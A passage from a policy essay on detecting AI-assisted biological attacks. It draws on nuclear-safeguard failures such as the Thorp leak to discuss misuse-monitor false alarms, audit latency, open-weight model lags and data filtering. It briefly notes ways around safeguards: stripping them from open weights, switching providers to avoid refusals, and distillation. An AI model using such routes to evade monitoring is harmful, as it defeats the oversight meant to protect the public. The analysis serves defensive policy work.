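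Requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm can reduce false alarms. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a system that flags people who match a certain number of suspicious attributes. As the required number rises, false alarms fall very quickly, while the system at first still flags most real targets. Past a certain point it misses more of them, so the best threshold is neither the lowest nor the highest.

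A second check can have a similar effect. If a check with the same error rates but independent mistakes examined the 50,000 flagged accounts, about 2,500 innocent users and eight attackers would remain. Ten reviewers could read those alarms in less than two weeks, but the company would miss about one more attacker in ten. False-alarm rates far below 5% are also possible. When Anthropic searched its contractors' conversations, the software flagged about one exchange in 110,000, though nobody knows how many dangerous ones it would have missed.

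Companies can also start from the number of alarms their staff can handle. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier method in which people can review only a fixed 2% of an AI system's activity. The paper sets its own alarm threshold using only harmless activity, which works because nearly everything a deployed monitor flags is harmless. However, if the software gives its highest score to 3% of harmless accounts, no threshold can bring the false alarm rate below 3% without turning the alarm off.

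The same work explains why a good test score can mislead a regulator. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, depends on how common misuse is, and misuse is far more common in test sets than in real traffic. The check with 90% detection and 5% false alarms would have a precision of 95% on a test set where half the cases are misuse, but only 0.02% among the million accounts.

*Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) suggests that the EU's AI Act could be read as requiring developers to warn their customers about this effect. Even before a court rules on that reading, a regulator can ask any company that buys or builds monitoring software how many false alarms it expects each week and how many people it employs to read them.

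### Goals that plants could not meet

Nuclear safeguards show why a goal should not be accepted as evidence of performance. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined whether the IAEA could meet its goals at large plants that handle plutonium. Lyman recounts that Miller considered a reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan, designed to extract plutonium from 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The goal was to detect the loss of 8 kg, about 0.1% of the plutonium passing through the plant annually, but measurements at such plants were typically accurate to only about 1%.

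The IAEA had a formula for the smallest loss that accounting could reliably reveal:

detectable loss = 3.29 × measurement uncertainty × plutonium processed between inventories

The factor of 3.29 gives a 95% chance of detection with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Miller's result for annual inventories was 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities, which implies an uncertainty of about 75 kg in the plant's annual balance. A state that took 8 kg would therefore set off the alarm with a probability of about 6%, barely higher than the 5% chance when nothing was missing.

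Weekly inventories would have made an abrupt loss of 8 kg detectable, because much less plutonium passes through the plant in a week. But no plant could stop to take stock that often. Operators could instead estimate the material inside running equipment, but those estimates added their own errors. By 2001 the IAEA's figure for the expected uncertainty at reprocessing plants was still 1%.

For a time the agency used both the 8 kg goal and a looser standard based on what accounting could detect at each plant. The looser standard had disappeared by 1991. Lyman acknowledges that some people saw this as a tightening of the rules, but suggests it may also have hidden how poor the accounting was. A regulator would do better to keep both numbers and publish them together, so that everyone can see how far accounting falls short of the goal.

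An inspectorate can meet its timeliness goals without detecting violations. *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials* (Roberts, 2012) examines illicit nuclear work in Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya. The IAEA appeared to have formally met its timeliness goals in all four cases, although the detailed evaluations aren't public. Its inspectors uncovered the violation only in North Korea. The goals covered declared material, and much of the illicit work took place elsewhere. An AI company could likewise review every alarm within a day and still miss an attacker on a platform where its classifiers were turned off.

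### The leak at Thorp

The Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield, in north-west England, shows that detection can be slow even in a place full of instruments. In or before August 2004, a pipe began to leak dissolved nuclear fuel onto the floor of a sealed concrete cell. The operator discovered the leak on 20 April 2005, at least eight months later. By then 83,000 litres had escaped, according to Livens and Bodel's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*. An early estimate put the plutonium in the liquid at 190 kg. The British regulator later put it at around 160 kg, according to World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*. The lower figure is still 20 significant quantities.

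The plant's safety case, the document that justified running it, stated that staff would detect such a leak within a few days. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, aimed to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium within a month. In 2001, the operator and Euratom had jointly told an IAEA symposium that a system for tracking material in near real time was "fully operational" at Thorp. Lyman found no sign that Euratom noticed the loss sooner than the operator did.

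Evidence of the leak was available almost from the start. Staff were supposed to test liquid from the bottom of the cell every three months, but between November 2003 and April 2005 they collected only one sample from the main collection point. That sample, from August 2004, contained uranium, as did samples from elsewhere in the cell over the next two quarters. Nobody acted on the results because the teams were confused about who should interpret them, and some staff had no training in the software.

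A gauge failed to give a warning because its float was stuck, and the float worked again once someone tapped the tube. Maintenance workers had checked the gauge's calibration but had never tested whether the whole instrument worked. The gauge had also been signalling a different fault for 85% of the time since 2000, so staff had grown used to ignoring it. New alarms pushed older ones down the screen, where people were less likely to see them.

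The first useful warning came in March 2005 from the department that accounted for nuclear material. Its calculations could take more than a month and were never meant to detect leaks. Confirming the cause took about another month.

The leak at Thorp was an accident, and the liquid never left the cell. A thief would have had to get the plutonium past other safeguards and out of the building, so the leak does not prove that a theft would have gone unnoticed for eight months. But a thief would also have tried to hide the loss. If the accounting took eight months to reveal an accident, there is little reason to expect it to reveal a careful theft within a month.

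The delay at Thorp might have been a few weeks or less if measured to the first sample containing uranium, but it was at least eight months if measured to when someone understood what was wrong.

### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor should first ask for latencies measured from records, not taken from the company's procedures. At an AI company, the dates of the first message, alarm, human review and ban would show where delays occur. The auditor should ask for the slowest cases as well as the median, because a company with a median of three days can still take four months over one case in ten. The auditor should also ask for the share of cases in which enough time remained for a response.

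Real cases will be too few to show whether an arrangement is fast enough. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and only five of its cases involve biology. If a company had five such cases and noticed every one in time, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

Exercises can provide evidence of whether an arrangement is fast enough. Aragon recommends tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a scenario, as well as mock attacks and computer simulations, because it is very hard to measure the success of a response any other way. For an AI company or a DNA seller, the equivalent is a harmless test case that the regulator has approved and the reviewers don't know about. A company would have to pass 29 such tests in a row to show with 95% confidence that it meets its deadline at least 90% of the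 time.

Each exercise should run from the first observable act until someone with the authority to intervene decides what to do. Testing only the classifier would repeat the mistake at Thorp, where workers calibrated the gauge without checking that it worked. A few people at the company and at the agency that receives its reports need to know about the exercise, so that nobody sends the police to a tester's home.

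Exercises can also show whether reviews are independent. If reviewers miss a test case, the auditor can leave it in place for the next review. If later reviews catch 20% of new test cases but only 5% of those missed before, the company should stop treating each review as an independent chance of detection.

Finally, the auditor should ask for a list of unresolved alarms by age, because average review times usually leave out alarms that are still open. If staff close 80 alarms within two days and leave another 20 open for six months, the company can report that it resolves alarms within two days. In a nuclear example from France, Euratom found in 2002 that an unacceptable amount of plutonium was unaccounted for at a plant in Cadarache, and it took about two years to accept the operator's explanation.

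Any alarm left open past the deadline should count as a failure, even if the user turns out to be innocent, because the company would have been just as slow with an attacker. In the 20-week example, the deadline is ten weeks after the first observable act. The list should also include alarms that are almost always on and name the person responsible for each open case. A long list of old alarms may mean that the company has too few reviewers or that its software flags too many people, and the auditor should find out which before recommending a remedy.

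The auditor also has to check what happened to earlier recommendations. Thorp had a similar leak in 1998, and an internal investigation produced 28 recommendations, most of them about the same gauges and samples. Nobody kept a formal record of which ones the plant had carried out. The investigation after the 2005 leak concluded that carrying out the recommendations properly would have prevented that leak.

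## What to do where monitoring cannot be fast enough

Some arrangements would fail an audit no matter how often a company reviewed its users, because nobody can see the attacker or because the attacker finishes before anyone can respond. In these cases, the regulator has to make an attack harder to prepare or less harmful.

### Where no interval helps

The clearest case is an open-weight model, for which the developer's monitoring latency is effectively infinite. The developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone can then run a private copy. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that after release the developer permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model.

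Someone who uses an open-weight model may still need to buy materials, so a supplier could notice them, but the earliest warning is lost. In the earlier example with three possible starting events, this would leave 8 of the 20 weeks.

Stricter monitoring by one company may also send users elsewhere. In one of its five biological cases, Anthropic found that a platform for scientists switched to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

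Monitoring can also miss state programmes, because a government with its own laboratories can run its own AI models. Anthropic describes a Chinese defence researcher who used Claude to build electronic-warfare software and also ran a separate model on an internal network. A biological programme could use only the internal model. Its staff might also have little to report, because they might not know the work's purpose. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

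An AI model can also finish helping an attacker before anyone reviews the conversation. If a conversation lasts an hour and reviewers check once a day, they will interrupt only about one conversation in 24. A later review can still prevent the attack only if the attacker's remaining physical work takes longer than the response.

### The lag as time to prepare defences

The best open-weight models usually take time to match what the best closed models, which people can use only through their developers, can already do. During this lag, developers can monitor most use of a new capability, and governments can prepare for when developers no longer can.

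AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* and the research group Epoch AI have both published estimates of the lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several more:

| Source and date | Capability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| AISI, December 2025 | General | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
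| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |

The most recent general estimate is therefore four months. The most recent estimate of any kind is for cyberattacks, at six to seven months. The table doesn't show a clear trend because the estimates use different tests, but AISI found a shorter lag than the six to ten months it measured in its own tests of models from 2025.

None of these figures measures biological capability, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other capabilities. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) similarly argues that a single number hides which skills the models have. Until someone publishes a figure for biology, a cautious regulator should plan for three or four months.

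The lag determines when work on a defence has to begin:

latest start = date a closed model reaches the capability + lag − time the defence takes

Suppose the lag is four months. If an update to DNA screening software takes two months, work can begin up to two months after a closed model reaches the dangerous capability. If a new vaccine plant takes 18 months, work has to begin 14 months before the model reaches it (both durations are arbitrary). The lag is therefore long enough for quick fixes, but governments have to start the slower ones based on a forecast.

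Developers could give governments more time by telling them about a dangerous capability as soon as they find it in testing. If a company tested a model for three months before releasing it, an immediate warning could give governments up to seven months to prepare instead of four.

Hosting companies may also provide partial protection for a shorter period after an open-weight release. The largest models need more computing power than most people own, so many users rent it from these companies, which could screen requests. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the best models within a year.

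Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, can shorten the lag. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to unauthorised distillation by the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic's research found that distillation can pass on dangerous biological capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little biology. Claude's safeguards do not pass to the new model. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude, but stopping them would also give governments longer to prepare.

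### What tests of open-weight models can justify

Because nobody can recall an open-weight model, the developer has to find any dangerous capability before release. The American company Reflection AI released the open-weight model Beam in November 2026. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model's risk for biological weapons as "Limited", meaning Beam does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Similarly, *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that a Meta model performed at or below the level of comparable open models on chemical and biological tests.

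Both companies compare their models with what is already available. This is reasonable for a single release, because a model that adds nothing new gives an attacker no extra help. But small increases add up over successive releases, so a regulator should also require a comparison with a fixed baseline, as for closed models.

Safeguards in open-weight models are also weaker. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the American biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested how often models refuse dangerous biological questions. The most cautious model refused almost all, while the best open-weight model refused less than half. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but its test covers many kinds of harm, so this figure is not comparable with SecureBio's.

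AISI points out that people who have a model's weights can often remove its safeguards, so refusal rates matter mainly for casual users. To assess the risk from a determined attacker, the regulator should look at what the model can do without safeguards. SecureBio finds that the leading models have outscored human experts on its biology tests. Open-weight models may soon do the same, although high scores on written tests have predicted laboratory success poorly.

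Developers of open-weight models argue that restricting them achieves little if rivals release equally capable ones. Open-weight models also let hospitals and companies keep their data on their own computers, and let outside researchers inspect the models for flaws. Reflection AI adds that open models spread AI's benefits among many people.

The argument about rivals is strong when an equivalent model is already available, but much weaker for the first open-weight model to reach a new level of biological capability. Holding that model back gains at least the time until the next developer catches up. If a rival would release a similar model three months later, the delay allows three months of preparation. That could be enough to update screening software, but the time would be wasted if nobody used it to prepare.

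*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for a middle path between fully open and fully closed release. For biology, one option would be to release most models freely but delay any that crossed a fixed capability threshold until an outside body had reviewed the tests. The threshold would last only if developers in several countries accepted it, and a regulator in one country can't assume they will.

### Checking people before they get help

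When a model can provide dangerous help faster than anyone can review it, the check has to happen before the model answers. Classifiers can immediately block clearly dangerous requests, but they can't do the same for dual-use work by experts. For that work, Anthropic concludes that trusted access is "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities". Trusted access would combine checks on the account and the institution with enough stored data to investigate misuse later.

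Trusted access also makes monitoring easier. In the earlier example, ten reviewers needed 36 weeks to read about 50,000 false alarms from a million accounts. If only 20,000 approved users could reach the sensitive capabilities, the same 5% error rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms, which ten reviewers could read in less than a week.

The main objection to restricting access is that it can be unfair. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that identity checks cause delays, raise privacy concerns and may exclude legitimate users who want to remain anonymous. Scientists at small or poorly funded institutions could struggle to qualify, even if their work on local diseases is valuable. Restricting access can also hinder outside scrutiny. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) warns that limiting access to biological models may make it harder to know what they can do.

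Narrow restrictions would reduce these problems. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that Steph Guerra, who led a RAND study of AI-enabled biological weapons, favours tiered access, with extra checks only for the data most useful to an attacker. Developers could also publish their criteria, offer appeals, accept approvals from an independent body and give outside testers access. Independent approval would be fairer than letting each company decide who may use its product.

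Approval can't replace later monitoring. Bruce Ivins, whom the Justice Department blamed for the anthrax letters, would probably have passed any check on his employer. A check on the scientist can also fail, because an honest scientist can work for a dangerous institution, such as Biopreparat, without knowing its purpose.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from the model

Open-weight models need a safeguard that still works after release. One candidate is data filtering, in which the developer removes dangerous material before training so the model never learns it. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) lists removing dangerous information as one of seven priorities.

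Filtering training data has an advantage over unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after training. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users may be able to reverse unlearning with modest effort. But developers struggle to find all the dangerous material to filter, and a model may work out some of the missing knowledge from harmless material.

Filtering can also damage medical research, because knowledge of how viruses cause disease helps people develop vaccines. Developers could train two models, a filtered one for public release and a complete one for approved scientists. This would cost more, and scientists without approval would still have the weaker model. The loss would be smaller if developers removed only a narrow set of material. They would have to test both versions on ordinary medical questions to measure how much useful knowledge the filtering removed.

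Data filtering deserves more effort than it seems to get. Reflection AI filtered Beam's training data for duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information, but postponed detection tailored to individual harms until future models. Once Beam was public, the company could no longer add this protection to the copies people had downloaded.

The same question arises for specialised models trained on biological data rather than text. Researchers at several universities have warned that developers often release these models without basic safety assessments (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). The Belfer Center wants a federal office to oversee biological data and control access to the most sensitive datasets. Owens notes that much of the data held by drug companies is already private, so new restrictions would mainly affect universities and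 research institutes, which are used to sharing their data.

### Materials and attribution

Controls on physical materials work regardless of how an attacker obtained the knowledge. Synthesis screening and laboratory licences can therefore stop someone who used an open-weight model, or no model at all. Dettman and colleagues also prioritize enforcing existing protections for materials and equipment, which should be quicker than writing new laws. The Frontier Model Forum adds vetting of laboratory staff, oversight of automated laboratories that work for paying clients, and export controls. These measures make research slower and more expensive for honest scientists, and they do little against a government that has its own supplies.

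Governments are more likely to respond to the risk of exposure. Attribution means establishing whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and who was responsible. The threat of punishment can deter an attack even if attribution would take months.

Under the earlier condition for deterrence, better attribution reduces the penalty needed to deter an attacker. To take two arbitrary percentages, if an attacker has a 10% chance of being identified, the penalty must be more than nine times the gain, but at 40% it only has to be more than one and a half times the gain. The Belfer Center recommends turning FELIX, a US intelligence research programme that looks for signs of genetic engineering, into a permanent service.

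CNAS (2024), a Washington research institute, considered large biological attacks by states unlikely in the near term because the weapons are imprecise and hard to manage. Attribution would give states another reason to hold back, though it would not deter an attacker who wants to be known. It can also be wrong, as Steven Hatfill's case showed, and a false accusation between governments could start a war. Officials should therefore publish how confident they are and let outside scientists check the evidence where secrecy allows.

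### Limiting the harm from any attack

Resilience means reducing the harm from an outbreak and recovering quickly. It helps against attacks by states or lone scientists, and against outbreaks that nobody caused deliberately. Vaccines give the most specific protection, but someone usually has to identify the disease before developing, testing and producing one. The Belfer Center proposes a "warm start", with clinical trial networks and manufacturing capacity ready before an emergency. It also warns that the United States increasingly depends on China for drug ingredients, which could leave a vaccine or treatment programme short of supplies.

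A well-fitting respirator filters airborne particles whether or not anyone has identified the germ, so a government can stockpile respirators without predicting the attack. But people still need an alarm to know when to put them on.

Ventilation, filters and some kinds of ultraviolet light reduce airborne virus in a building even before anyone notices an outbreak. To illustrate with arbitrary figures, suppose an outbreak starts with ten new cases and each infected person infects 1.5 others. The tenth round of infection would then have about 580 new cases. If cleaner air prevented 40% of infections, each infected person would infect only 0.9 others, and the tenth round would have three or four new cases. If it prevented 20%, the tenth round would have about 60.

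Achieving a 40% reduction would be difficult. If half of all infections happened in buildings with the equipment, it would have to prevent 80% of the infections there. Cleaner air also does nothing against diseases that spread through food or insects.

Cost is the most common objection to resilience, because a government may pay to maintain stockpiles and equipment for decades without an attack. But cleaner air and faster vaccine production also reduce ordinary illness, so counting only their benefit against terrorism understates their value. Respirator stockpiles are harder to justify this way because they expire and are rarely useful outside an emergency.

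Strong defences may also discourage attacks, because an adversary has less reason to attack if the attack is unlikely to spread or bring any advantage. The Belfer Center calls this "deterrence by resilience". It is a more convincing argument for a government with a strategic aim than for someone who would be satisfied with a few deaths. Prevention is still necessary against that kind of attacker. Prevention is also better for the victims, since resilience starts to help them only after someone has released the agent.

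### How to divide the effort

The regulator should divide the effort according to who could notice each kind of attacker, and whether enough time would remain to stop them:

| Situation | What monitoring can still do | Where to put extra effort |
|---|---|---|
| A beginner who needs a company's model for weeks | Recognise the pattern before the work is complete | Faster review and referral |
| A skilled user who gets all the help in one session | Identify the person if enough physical work remains | Real-time blocking, trusted access, control of materials |
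| A user of an open-weight model | Notice suspicious purchases | Tests and data filtering before release, control of materials, resilience |
| A state programme | Very little | Intelligence work, attribution, resilience |

The money for stopping attackers should not all go toward the best-monitored group. Suppose 60 of every 100 attackers use monitored services, and monitoring stops half of those 60 in time. That leaves 70 attackers. Raising the success rate of monitoring from 50% to 60% would stop six more, and even perfect monitoring would leave the 40 who don't use those services. A control on materials that stopped 15% of the 70 would stop ten or eleven.

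If half of the monitored attackers switched to open-weight models, the same improvement in monitoring would stop only three more attackers. The regulator should therefore re-estimate the share of attackers who are monitored whenever open-weight models improve, even though any estimate will be rough. If few attackers could use open-weight models effectively, though, better monitoring might be the cheapest protection available.

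Monitoring also provides information that the other measures need. Anthropic learned from its cases which research interested state institutions, and this could help governments decide what to prepare for. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a report on exercises about advanced AI, suggests that governments track how dangerous capabilities spread. A regulator could do this by repeating the same biology tests on each leading closed and open-weight model, which would also provide the missing figure for the lag between the two types.

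When a closed model crosses a dangerous threshold, the regulator should set a deadline three or four months later and assume that an open-weight model will have the same capability by then. DNA sellers should update their screening and health agencies should check their stocks by that deadline. According to Guerra, quoted by Owens, AI had not crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology by August 2026. Governments may therefore still have time for measures that take years, such as building vaccine plants and improving ventilation, but only if they start before a test shows that these measures are needed.
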